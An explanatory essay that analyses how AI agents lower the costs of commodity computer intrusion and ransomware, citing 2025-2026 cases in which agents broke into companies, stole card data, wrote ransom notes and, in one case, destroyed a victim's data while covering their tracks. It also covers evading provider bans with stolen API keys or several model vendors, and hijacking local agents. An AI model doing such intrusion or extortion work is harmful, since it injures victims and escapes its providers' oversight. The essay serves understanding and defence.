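# AI agents and the economics of ordinary computer intrusion

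## Intrusion, AI agents and the attacker's costs

Computer intrusion is entry into a computer system without the owner's permission. Some intruders are spies and some want attention, but many want money. Most of those who want money follow a routine called commodity intrusion, in which they use widely available tools, known flaws, stolen passwords or access bought from someone else, and target whichever victims are easy. Commodity intrusion often ends in extortion. The criminals encrypt the victim's files with ransomware and offer to sell the key, or copy the files and threaten to publish them, or do both.

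The work between breaking into a computer system and demanding money has required a person with some skill and time. AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them operate a computer, now do part of this work. Researchers and AI companies disagree about how much this reduces the skill and money a criminal needs, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they measure different things.

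### One break-in, stage by stage

Penfold Tiles is a fictional wholesaler with thirty employees. Its bookkeeper sometimes works from a home computer on which a teenager has installed a pirated game. The game came with a stealer, malware that collects the passwords saved in a web browser. The person running the stealer has never heard of Penfold and sells the stolen passwords in bulk on a criminal marketplace.

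The next person in the chain is an initial access broker. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes how brokers sort and resell access to computer systems. They buy stolen passwords in bulk or scan for vulnerable systems themselves, then check which accesses work and pick out the likely businesses. They look up each firm's size and value in company records and resell the good accesses at a higher price, with Penfold's among the cheaper ones.

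A ransomware affiliate buys it. Affiliates carry out intrusions with a ransomware group's tools and share the proceeds with the group. In the next stage, called post-exploitation, the affiliate finds out what is on Penfold's network, gains wider access, and reaches the things the firm cannot do without, such as its order system and customer accounts. Much of the software for this stage is hard to ban because it is legitimate, built for system administrators or security testers. The NCSC and NCA add that many of the criminals are not expert attackers.

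The next step is to demand a ransom. The ransomware group supplies the encrypting program, often a channel for negotiation, and a website on which to publish stolen files if Penfold refuses. In return it takes a cut, which was about 45% until shortly before the white paper and has been lower since, because the groups compete for affiliates. That competition has continued. *IOCTA 2026* (eucrim, 2026), a summary of Europol's yearly assessment of internet crime, counts more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and reports that the services now add AI tools to attract affiliates. If Penfold pays, someone still has to turn the cryptocurrency into money the criminals can spend, usually through services that split and shuffle the payment to hide its origin. Turning access into spendable money, which takes several people, is called monetisation.

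Nobody in this chain set out to attack Penfold. The NCSC and NCA stress that criminals gain most of their access opportunistically and sort through it afterwards, and that few victims pay.

The chain is also simpler than many real intrusions. One group may perform several of the stages, and an unpatched device would have worked as well as the password. According to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of its incident-response firm Mandiant, the median hand-off from the group that gained access to a second group took more than eight hours in 2022. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the median fell to 22 seconds in 2025, and explains that the first group now often delivers the second group's malware directly instead of selling the access on a forum. But this two-group pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's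 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.

### Three situations involving a local agent

An AI model by itself only produces output such as text. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of criminal forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) explain how a model becomes part of an agent. Developers train the model to write requests in a fixed form, such as a request to read a certain file. A surrounding program detects those requests, carries them out and returns the results to the model, which then writes its next request. The model and program running in this loop make up the agent. A local agent runs on an ordinary computer and has access to its files, programs and passwords, whether the model is on the same machine or the agent reaches it over the internet.

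Talk of criminals using local agents may refer to any of three situations, which differ in who pays for the model and who can switch it off.

**The attacker installs the agent.** It runs on the attacker's own computer, on a rented server or inside the victim's network, and it usually calls a commercial model, so the provider can watch for abuse and ban the account. But the attacker may be using someone else's account. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes suspected affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters who stole victims' API keys and used one of them to run further attacks for roughly three weeks. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a paid online service on the key owner's account.

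**The agent is already on the victim's machine.** Suppose Penfold's bookkeeper has an assistant that reads the mail, opens spreadsheets and logs in to the bank's website. MITRE D3FEND's *Local AI Agent*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, states that whoever takes control of such an agent gains the same level of access as the agent has. The attacker doesn't have to install an agent or pay for a model, because Penfold has already done so.

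**The attacker runs an open-weight model.** Anyone can download the model's files and run it without its developer's supervision, so no provider can ban the attacker's account or read the traffic. Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research that finds these models less well guarded and more prone to abuse. This situation overlaps with the other two, since an agent on either side of the break-in can use an open-weight model. It deserves separate treatment because the provider is the only outside party who could otherwise intervene.

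### What an attempt costs and what it earns

The attacker's accounts fit on one line:

$$\text{expected profit} = p_{\text{reach}} \times p_{\text{pay}} \times N - C$$

Here $p_{\text{reach}}$ is the chance that an attempt reaches something valuable, $p_{\text{pay}}$ is the chance that the victim then pays, $N$ is what remains of the payment after the ransomware group and the launderers take their shares, and $C$ is the cost of the attempt.

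The idea is older than language models. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, requires that an attacker's average gain exceed the cost. The average includes failed attacks, and the cost includes finding victims and monetising the attacks. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) makes the same point using the example of pet names. A dog's name will sometimes get an attacker into a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

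*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) supplies numbers. They are old, and useful only as an illustration. It puts the cost of an attack at $4,200, the share of attacks that succeed in encrypting data at 54% and the share of victims who pay at 56%. Multiply the two chances and about 30% of attempts earn something, so the smallest ransom that covers the cost is $4,200 divided by 0.3024, or $13,889. (The sum leaves out the ransomware group's cut.)

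If labour makes up 40% of the cost of an attempt and agents remove 90% of that labour, the total cost falls by 36% (0.4 × 0.9). The remaining 64% would be bought access, servers, tools and the leftover human work. Even if agents did all the labour for free, the saving would be only 40%. Claims that AI has made some task ten times cheaper are often true of that task, but the total cost of an attempt may fall by much less.

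Applied to the 2021 figures, the saving brings the cost of an attempt down from $4,200 to $2,688. Its effect depends heavily on the victim:

| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $4,200 | $2,688 |
| Smallest ransom that breaks even | $13,889 | $8,889 |
| Expected profit, victim who would pay $170,404 | $47,330 | $48,842 |
| Expected profit, victim who would pay $12,000 | –$571 | $941 |

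*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* takes the $170,404 estimate for mid-sized American organisations from the security company Sophos. On these numbers, attacking one of those organisations was already so profitable that the saving adds only about 3% to the profit. Attacking Penfold, which might be able to pay $12,000, goes from losing money to making a small profit.

There are many firms like Penfold. If we assume, not unreasonably, that halving the ransom doubles the number of firms able to pay it, then lowering the break-even ransom by 36% makes 56% more firms worth attacking. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) describe the same effect for software in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*. An attack on a program with 10,000 users costs less to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals have left the small programs alone. Anything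 that lowers the fixed cost of developing an attack makes more of these programs worth attacking.

When attempts cost less, attackers can also select targets less accurately. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 would yield a profit, and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts. The attacker must then find outward signs that are 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest, which is very hard. If the cost of an attempt falls by 36%, the attacker needs one success in about 31 attempts, so the signs need to be only 320 times as common, which is still hard.

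The analysis so far assumes that agents work as well as the people they replace. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) treats the chance of success as depending on what both attacker and defender spend, and AI can change that chance as well as the cost, in either direction. An agent that saves 36% of the cost but reaches valuable data 36% less often leaves the break-even ransom unchanged. Carlini and colleagues are not very worried about errors, because an attacker who loses a tenth of the attempts to a model's mistakes loses only a tenth of the takings. That is reasonable for a $170,000 victim, but for Penfold a tenth of the takings is $363, more than a third of the expected profit.

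A better objection to the 36% figure is that it covers money but not time. If agents remove 90% of the labour in each attempt, the same affiliate can make ten times as many attempts. Herley distinguishes attacks that scale from attacks that need fresh effort for every victim. Bulk phishing email scales because doubling the number of recipients adds very little cost. Post-exploitation has needed fresh effort because every network is different. If agents make it even partly scalable, the number of attempts could grow much faster than the fall in cost suggests.

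Whether it grows depends on the bottleneck, the step that limits how much crime anyone can complete however cheap the other steps become. In Herley's example of bank fraud, stealing passwords was easy and scaled well, but thieves needed people willing to pass the money through their own accounts, and each person could be used for one or two transfers at most. Recruiting them was the bottleneck, so cheaper passwords would not have led to more fraud. Ransomware criminals may have faced a similar limit in 2021. If an attempt really cost $4,200 and the typical mid-sized victim paid twelve times the break-even ransom, they had good reason to make many more attempts than they did. Either the true cost was much higher once skilled time was counted, or something other than cost was holding them back. Agents matter much more if cost was the limit.

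### Novices, experts and total harm

Arguments about AI and crime tend to slide between three questions: whether novices can do more than before, whether experts can do more, and whether total harm rises. The answers can differ. Imagine 100 experienced crews who each make twenty attempts a year and complete 30% of them, and 1,000 novices who each make five and complete 1%. The crews account for 600 intrusions and the novices for 50. Agents that triple the novices' success rate add 100 intrusions. Agents that merely let the crews make a fifth more attempts add 120. Someone who looked only at the novices would report a revolution, and would have missed the larger change. (If agents also drew in ten times as many novices, the order would reverse, which is why the number of people entering the trade matters as much as what each of them can do.)

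Who counts as a novice is also becoming less clear. Anthropic reviewed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration now separates high-risk from low-risk actors better than technical skill does. A person may know little about networks but be very good at directing agents. The review covers only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may overstate or understate the abilities of criminals in general.

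The harm from intrusions should be measured separately from what criminals earn. Herley gives the example of the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours taking over his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiping several devices. Honan suffered a good deal but lost no money directly, and Herley doubts that anyone could have earned much from the access.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) make the most systematic attempt to estimate total damage in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They built nine attack scenarios and estimated how AI would change each factor, using nine human experts for one scenario and language models to simulate experts at larger scale. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised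 expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor drove the increase, and AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which is sensible because so many came from simulated experts. The four factors are still useful for checking any claim that agents have made crime worse, since anyone making the claim should be able to identify which factors changed.

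There are three competing views on these questions. Anthropic's September 2026 report says AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced groups and individuals, so that one person can now sustain campaigns that recently needed many skilled operators. Hughes and colleagues, who studied criminal forums up to July 2026, argue that technical skill was never the main limit on this kind of crime and that AI mostly helps people who already had that skill. The third view appears in the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, an announcement of the same study. On this view, the most pressing risk is that businesses and ordinary people are installing AI products with weak security, because criminals need little effort or skill to exploit them.

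## The case that agents replace skilled intruders

Anthropic bases its case for the first view on labour. In a September 2026 report on misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, it argues that governments had better intruders than criminals did because they could pay people to study targets, build tools, break in and sort through what they stole. It says agents can now do most of this work, against many victims at once and at any hour.

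The argument is that agents make intrusion cheaper, especially the work after entry. It doesn't require AI to invent new kinds of attack. The intruders in Anthropic's cases mostly used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, as commodity intruders always have. A firm with unusual old systems used to get some protection because those systems were unfamiliar to intruders. Anthropic thinks this protection is gone, because an agent can make sense of an obscure set-up almost as easily as a common one.

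Anthropic attributes the whole effect to the cost of attacks and leaves the potential payoff from each victim largely unchanged, so the difference lies in marginal victims such as Penfold Tiles.

All of this happened on Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. If the report is right about the weaker models, criminals could probably do more with the stronger ones than it describes, provided they could get past the safeguards.

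### One token, three hours

The main evidence from criminal cases concerns several operators Anthropic suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials, which they gathered in bulk. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

In one intrusion, an operator started with a single stolen developer token, a code that lets software act on a programmer's behalf, and had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment about three hours later. A very good human intruder might do the same on a good day, so the speed alone doesn't prove much. It matters more that the operators could carry out such intrusions at companies they had never studied. Anthropic writes that the operators often may not have understood the victim's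 systems. They gave the agent a general goal and left the details to it.

Another affiliate broke into a company that sells software over the internet and used that access to reach its customers. The affiliate took data belonging to roughly 200 of them, and then, in about 34 hours, copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens covering over 40 corporate accounts. Agents did nearly all of the work. This is impressive, but it was a single intrusion. The customers all kept their data with the same supplier, which presumably stored it in much the same way for each of them, so the agents didn't have to find their way around 200 different networks.

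The operators stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the victim to pay. They also reached airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records. Their income is much less clear. The only earnings Anthropic quantifies for these affiliates are $7,000 in rewards for reporting security flaws. One affiliate claimed to have collected that money from two of the companies the same person had broken into and extorted.

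Two other cases in the report bear on an attacker's costs, though neither had to do with profit. In the spring of 2026 a single French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and broke into at least 14. Working alone, the activist also built a search engine for looking up people connected with a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data. Either job would once have taken a small team a good deal of work.

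A Russian-speaking espionage group, which Anthropic links to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used agents to automate the time-consuming work of rebuilding detected malware. Intruders have to rebuild a malicious program once security products learn to recognise it, and defenders count on this to slow them down. The group's agents checked whether any product had detected its tools and rebuilt them when one had, while the human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the process. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, "at least in theory". The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and had its own custom toolkit, so the case shows what experts gain from agents. The method would lower the cost of commodity intrusion only if ordinary criminals copied it, and they may not need to, because many of them rely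 on legitimate software made for administrators.

### An extortionist in 2025

The idea that one person with an agent could do the work of a team was already a year old. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against at least 17 organisations in a month. The targets included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole sensitive records and threatened to publish them, but encrypted nothing. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin.

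Besides running programs on the victims' networks, Claude Code helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to work out how much to ask for, and wrote ransom notes that mentioned each victim's figures and legal worries. In the chain that led to Penfold, the affiliate and whoever handles the negotiation do those tasks.

But the operator had also given the agent a file of preferred methods, with a checklist for each new network and a scheme for ranking targets. Someone who can write such a file, or recognise a good one, knows how intrusions work. The agent saved the operator a great deal of labour and may have supplied knowledge the operator lacked, but it started with the operator's instructions.

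### 1,200 websites for $5,000

The campaign that began on 25 September 2026 needed much less instruction. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found it by looking for control panels that criminals had left open on the internet. The panels belonged to Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. According to *Inside Cairn* (Snorre 2026), the operator gives the program a starting point and a goal. The agents investigate, post each fact they find on a shared board, and use the board to decide what to try next, until they reach the goal or stop. A person can add hints to the board but doesn't have to.

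More than 20 of the open panels looked malicious, and all of those seemed to be run for money. The busiest cluster had 14 panels, Chinese-language instructions and over 1,100 attack projects, aimed mostly at organisations in the United States, Japan and Australia. Assigning tasks to the agents also appeared to be largely automated. A typical task came with a list of online shops that software had already checked were accepting orders.

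Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) identified the victims, who included the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The same story, as it appeared in Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), gives the totals. By mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The instructions ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of model access, apparently a mixture of Claude Code and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using the rounded totals:

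$$\frac{\$5{,}000}{1{,}200\ \text{attempts}} \approx \$4.17 \qquad\qquad \frac{\$5{,}000}{100\ \text{breaches}} = \$50$$

About one attempt in twelve succeeded, and a success typically took around 23 hours. At that rate, a hundred successes take 2,300 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person, even without counting the eleven failures for every success. Agent hours aren't equivalent to human hours, since a skilled intruder would work faster in some places and give up much earlier in others. Still, no criminal with other options would spend three working days trying to get into a medium-sized shop's website, but the time no longer matters when it costs $50. In this respect the agents didn't replace anyone, because nobody would have paid a person to do this work.

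Some of the agents' work was good. In one case they found no flaws in a big company's main application, so they searched public records for related systems and found a control panel. They then spent hours turning a subtle flaw in the panel into a way to run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly thirty years, told Reuters that this was not the level of a "script kiddie", a beginner who runs other people's tools without understanding them.

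### How solid the $50 is

Fagerland had no bill to work from. According to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), NorForge estimated that a project cost about $5 and that about 10% of projects succeeded, which implies a cost of about $50 per successful breach. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that the panels showed no totals for model use that could be used to check this. If a project cost $15 and only 5% succeeded, a breach would cost $300.

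The count of successes is also uncertain, because it depends largely on what the agents recorded. NorForge confirmed at least one intrusion directly, but it is unlikely to have checked a hundred.

A better-documented campaign supports a similar conclusion. Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, reconstructs it from a server that the security company Gambit recovered from the attacker. The operator's account balance showed $7,005.71 spent on models in the four weeks to 25 August. The operator continued for three more weeks at about twice the daily volume, and Sela estimates the full cost at $12,000 to $18,000. The $25 in the title is the operator's own average cost for a completed scan of a target, whether or not the agents got in, so it isn't the cost of a breach.

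Each breached company cost the operator roughly $53 to $116. Subtracting the first $7,006 leaves between $4,994 and $10,994 for the last three weeks, or $238 to $524 a day. In six of those days, from 10 to 15 September, the operator launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Dividing six days' spending by 27 gives the cost per company. This assumes that the operator spent evenly over the three weeks, and the true number of victims may be higher, which would lower the estimate.

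In November another operator tried the same approach on richer targets. Over nine days the operator used agents to attack 26 payment and affiliate companies, at a cost of about $3 each, and took card data from three. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarises an investigation by the security company SOCRadar, which found the operator's open server.

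| Campaign in 2026 | Tried | Broken into | Model cost per attempt | Model cost per breach | Known haul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online retailers, 10–15 September (Sela) | 105 projects | at least 27 companies | $14–$30 | $53–$116 | at least 600,000 unexpired cards, over the whole campaign |
| Online shops, from 25 September (Claims Journal) | over 1,200 sites | over 100 companies | about $4 | about $50 | none established |
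| Payment companies, 17–25 November (ThreatRoundup) | 26 companies | 3 that lost card data | about $3 | about $26 | 737,793 card numbers |

These campaigns may not be independent. The operators in the first two wrote in Chinese, used Cairn and targeted online shops, and the second campaign started three days after Sela published an account of the first. The second group could easily be the same people as the first, or have learned from them. The agreement between the figures is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, but all three figures for the model bill per breach are in the tens or low hundreds of dollars.

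### What the $50 leaves out

The operator's time is the easiest omission to estimate. In the campaign Sela describes, the operator typed 1,951 messages to the agent directing it. If each took five minutes, including reading the agent's output, the total was about 163 hours. That is about four weeks of full-time work for a campaign Sela calls "almost entirely unattended". At $50 an hour, it would cost about $8,100, roughly half to two thirds of the model bill. The September campaign was more automated and probably needed fewer hours, but 163 hours would add $81 to the cost of each of its 100 breaches, bringing the total to $131 per breach.

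Setup also takes work and money. The operator whose server Gambit recovered had loaded the directing agent with 121 files of saved know-how, 78 of them for attacks. Somebody had to write or collect those files, rent the servers and get three separate programs working together. Most of this happens only once, so it adds little per target when there are hundreds of them, and the next criminal can copy much of it.

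The serious gap in the argument is that nobody has shown that the September operator made money. Snorre judges that the operator wanted lasting access to shops and their payment systems in order to profit from it later. Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. Deere found no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. For $50 the attacker got into a SharkNinja-branded website, but the company said that the site carried only product support pages and was separate from its other systems.

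*Winning the Ransomware Lottery* puts the cost of a ransomware attack at $4,200, which covers an attempt to encrypt a victim's data and demand money for it. The $50 buys a foothold, which is closer to what an initial access broker sells, so it would also be wrong to conclude from these two figures that agents have made crime 84 times cheaper.

Even so, a foothold that costs $131 doesn't have to be worth much. A hundred of them cost $13,100, which a single profitable victim could cover. Doubling the operator's hours or tripling the model bill would make little difference, but the criminals might earn nothing if they couldn't sell the access or had nobody to turn stolen cards into cash. The 737,793 card numbers SOCRadar reported had not appeared for sale when it published, although the operator had arranged them in the layout that shops for stolen cards use.

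With these reservations, the cases do show a change since August 2025. The 2025 extortionist hit at least 17 organisations in a month, and the September campaign got into the websites of about 100 companies in three weeks. The operator's instructions shrank from a file of methods to a few lines. The 2025 operator used one company's model, and Anthropic could ban the accounts. Sela's operator used models from three developers, so a ban by one of them would have been only an inconvenience. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, interviewed in Forlini's (2026) *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, attributes the growth in such attacks to models that write and read code much better and can operate other software. The number of targets one person could break into clearly rose over the year, but the 2025 extortionist got closer to being paid, having taken sensitive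 records and delivered ransom demands.

### Hours and know-how

"Replacing skilled intruders" can mean replacing the hours they put in, or replacing their knowledge so that someone without it can do the job. There is good evidence that agents replace the hours but little that they replace the knowledge, and most objections to Anthropic's view rest on that lack of evidence.

Several of the operators in Anthropic's report were already skilled. The French-speaking affiliate with the ten servers also ran an online shop for stolen cards. A Russian-speaking criminal had a history of intrusions at hotel-booking and financial companies, and demanded or hoped to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. The Midnight Blizzard case is another clear example. Two operators in a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned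 at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. That group's agents found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in a month. This is a striking result for students, but it is weaker evidence for Anthropic's argument because they were training for exactly this work.

The messages on the server that Gambit recovered suggest an operator of intermediate skill. The operator used the trade's vocabulary, knew which kinds of access to ask for and noticed when a piece of planted code looked conspicuous, but at other times asked the agent whether there was anything worth pursuing. The criminals Fagerland described left their panels open to anyone, and one of them exposed full access to the server that held the stolen data. These mistakes fit the idea that the agents were better at breaking into servers than the criminals were at securing their own,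 though professionals make such mistakes too. The sample is also biased, because researchers are more likely to find careless operators than careful ones.

Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases it found, not typical misuse. They therefore show what is possible but are almost no evidence of how often it happens. Selecting cases this way can also make agents look more capable than they usually are.

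A provider also sees only what its own users ask for. It doesn't see the criminals who run open-weight models, and it usually can't tell what a user could have done a year earlier without help, which is the comparison that any claim about uplift needs. Sela's and Snorre's evidence addresses part of this objection, since it comes from the attackers' own machines and covers models from other developers, though both work for security companies, which have their own reasons to stress the danger. But their evidence doesn't show what the attackers could have done without agents. Criminals were scanning the internet for vulnerable sites and breaking into them in bulk long before agents existed, and some of the hundred companies would have been breached with an ordinary scanner. The best sign that agents added something is Sela's finding that they took mostly different routes into different victims,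 which a scanner that tries one known flaw everywhere cannot do.

There is also some doubt about how many people were involved. Reuters and the headlines that followed it describe one hacker. Snorre describes a "cluster" of activity, and sometimes a group, linked by what the panels had in common. If five people ran those 14 panels, the campaign was still cheap, but it is weaker evidence of what an individual can do.

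Anthropic itself limits the claim. The people in its cases still made the decisions that mattered most to them, especially whom to attack and how to make money from the results. More autonomy also did not reliably mean more harm, since a human directed every step in several of the most serious intrusions. An agent's clumsiness can also cause harm. In at least one of the break-ins Sela describes, the agent's routine for covering its tracks destroyed the victim's data, with no financial gain for the attacker.

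Testing the second meaning requires an operator who demonstrably knew little beforehand. In one recorded case, a novice breached 14 companies, but most of the people in Anthropic's main criminal cases had either some relevant experience or a past that outsiders can't check. For them, agents removed much of the need for colleagues. Whether agents also remove the need to learn how to break into computers depends on how much of that knowledge the operator still has to supply when the agent gets stuck.

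## The case that technical skill was never the main limit

Anthropic's argument depends on the assumption that the skill to break into computers was very valuable to criminals because few of them had it. Hughes and colleagues, the three British academics who studied criminal forums, doubt this. They think most cybercrime already runs on tools and services built by others. If so, a model that makes technical skill easy to get is supplying a skill that most criminals were already managing without.

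Part of the dispute is about what to compare AI with. Uplift means how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Beginners rarely write their own programs. They download scripts that already work, so a model that writes one for them may add almost nothing. The uplift would be enormous if they otherwise had to write the program by hand.

### How skill became something to buy

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people committed most cybercrime, using tools they built themselves. Later, skilled people sold tools to beginners, who struggled to use them, so a second trade developed in helping customers set them up. Sellers then found they could earn more by running the tools themselves and charging for the results. This arrangement, called cybercrime as a service, lets the affiliate who attacks Penfold Tiles get ransomware without knowing how to build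 it. Much of the remaining work is tedious upkeep, which criminal businesses hand to badly paid contractors, as *Crime is boring* describes.

Collier and Clayton (2022) observe in *A "sophisticated attack"?* that most cybercrimes are run-of-the-mill, but that news reports describe almost every one as a sophisticated attack. They blame incentives. A firm that has lost its customers' data looks less careless if the attack seems sophisticated.

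Collier also co-wrote the forum study with two others, and he and Clayton both helped develop the theory it uses. They expected roughly what the study found. The earlier papers and the study therefore shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other, though that doesn't make the finding wrong.

### Six stages, applied to the work after entry

The theory comes from *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021), which treats cybercriminals as people running start-ups. The theory's six stages are preconditions (what has to exist before anyone can attempt a crime), barriers to entry (what a newcomer must get past), pathways to scale (how a successful criminal can grow), bottlenecks (where growth gets stuck), weak defence (why defenders fail) and saturation (what finally limits the opportunity).

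Unlike ordinary founders, criminals can't raise investment, so they have to pay for growth out of profits. In a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, a security research blog, the researchers compare this to running "a tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

The framework covers cybercrime in general, and some of its stages fit post-exploitation better than others. Extorting Penfold requires a network that strangers can reach, a market in stolen passwords and a way to receive payment anonymously. All three existed before AI agents.

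The argument about skill concerns barriers to entry, and post-exploitation fits the theory poorly. Someone who wants to knock a website offline can rent the attack from a service and type in an address. Penfold's affiliate can rent the ransomware too, but still has to find the order system on a network nobody has described in advance. Technical skill could therefore matter little in cybercrime as a whole and still be a real barrier in post-exploitation.

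Agents may matter even more for helping criminals expand. Ransomware groups have grown by recruiting affiliates, each of whom takes a share, whereas an agent lets one person attempt more networks at little extra cost. This is more attractive when finance is scarce, since a criminal who can't borrow may still be able to afford a few thousand dollars' worth of model access. Hughes and colleagues list the shortage of capital among the reasons criminals innovate slowly, but it also gives criminals a reason to respond strongly when expansion suddenly becomes cheap.

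The sceptics are on firmer ground with bottlenecks. Take a crew that can buy 50 accesses a month, work through 10 networks and negotiate with 12 victims. The number of extortion attempts it completes is the smallest of the three:

$$\min(50,\ 10,\ 12) = 10$$

If agents triple the number of networks a crew can break into from 10 to 30, but the crew can negotiate with only 12 victims, it completes 12 attempts instead of 10, a gain of only 20%. A second crew that can negotiate with only 8 victims gains nothing. The claim that skill was never the main limit means that most criminals are like the second crew.

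*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) summarises older evidence of this pattern from spam research, which found that a handful of banks processed the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements. Criminals could easily replace accounts, web addresses and servers, but not the banks. Ransomware groups avoid those banks by taking cryptocurrency, though somebody must still launder it and the victim must still agree to pay. Agents can also ease some of these limits, as when the extortionist of 2025 used one to do part of the negotiator's job.

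A firm like Penfold probably has nobody watching its network at night, so agents can't weaken its defences much. Larger firms use software that looks for familiar patterns, and Hughes and colleagues expect the variety of AI-generated material to make the software less effective. However, a criminal who relies on a commercial model also faces opposition from the model's provider.

If cheap intrusion sends more criminals after the same firms, each criminal can eventually expect to earn less from attacking another firm. Hughes and colleagues predict that automation would make ransomware crews compete harder for infected machines, servers and customers.

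### 97,895 threads

The data come from CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, spanning over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "Claude", "GPT", "prompt" and "model" and found 808,526 threads. Removing threads that began before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025.

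They read 3,203 of these closely. Six hundred were drawn at random, half spread across forums and dates and half across topics. They found the other 2,603 by running an open-weight model over the whole set to flag threads about coding or hacking with AI. About 80% of the flagged threads were relevant, although the model put nearly all of them in the wrong category. One researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

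The model's selections were longer and more detailed than the random draws, but they came from the fairly small number of conversations about coding with AI. On their own, they would have given what the researchers call a "wholly misleading" picture. The random draws were essential because they contained uses of AI that were more common and entirely absent from the model's selections.

The researchers later extended the data to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. This update is the most informative part of the study on agents, but it has the weakest support. The search found 77,395 more threads in seven months, over four times the earlier monthly rate, though some may be late additions to the collection. The researchers closely read only 575 threads for the update, less than a fifth as many as before. The model had flagged all but 27 of these, so the update relies almost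 entirely on the model's flagging, which the researchers had warned against using alone.

### Novices, experts and unsold software

In 2023, many people on the forums were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertised as unrestricted and specially trained for crime. The best known was WormGPT. Most people who posted about these products wanted free access or were speculating about the future. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned much from the chatbots or used them to build working tools. People who said they had developed one such product later described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

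Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) reached a similar view from a smaller sample. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* examined more than 160 forum conversations over seven months and found curiosity mixed with doubt. Help Net Security's article on the study, *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, explains that many of the AI products simply resold access to a mainstream model with a prepared prompt. Buyers complained about quality, and the services often didn't last long.

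Beginners did little better with ordinary models. When one beginner posted a guide to using a model to disguise malware, a more experienced member replied that if this was the next generation of malware, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

Experienced coders got more out of the models, mostly by spending less time looking up errors and writing routine code, though they lost some of that time checking the results. Several argued that people who can't tell which part of a program is broken can't ask a model to fix it. Recorded Future's *AI Malware*, which assesses cases up to late 2025, also concludes that AI strengthened existing methods without creating new ones. Recorded Future sells security, so it has little reason to understate the threat, which makes its conclusion more credible.

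Beginners need almost no technical skill to commit cybercrime with finished scripts, but they need quite a lot to judge whether a model's new script works, so a lack of skill can still stop them from benefiting from AI. An agent removes part of that need when it tests its own work and corrects its own mistakes, as the agents in the autumn campaigns did for most of a day at a time. Hughes and colleagues also cite an experiment from early 2025 in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but that result is a poor guide to the agents of late 2026.

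The researchers found almost no discussion of AI agents that would set up servers, manage infected machines or turn stolen goods into cash. Criminals adopted AI where they had already automated heavily, in spam websites, social media bots and romance fraud. It helped most by making automated activity look human, so that platforms would not ban it.

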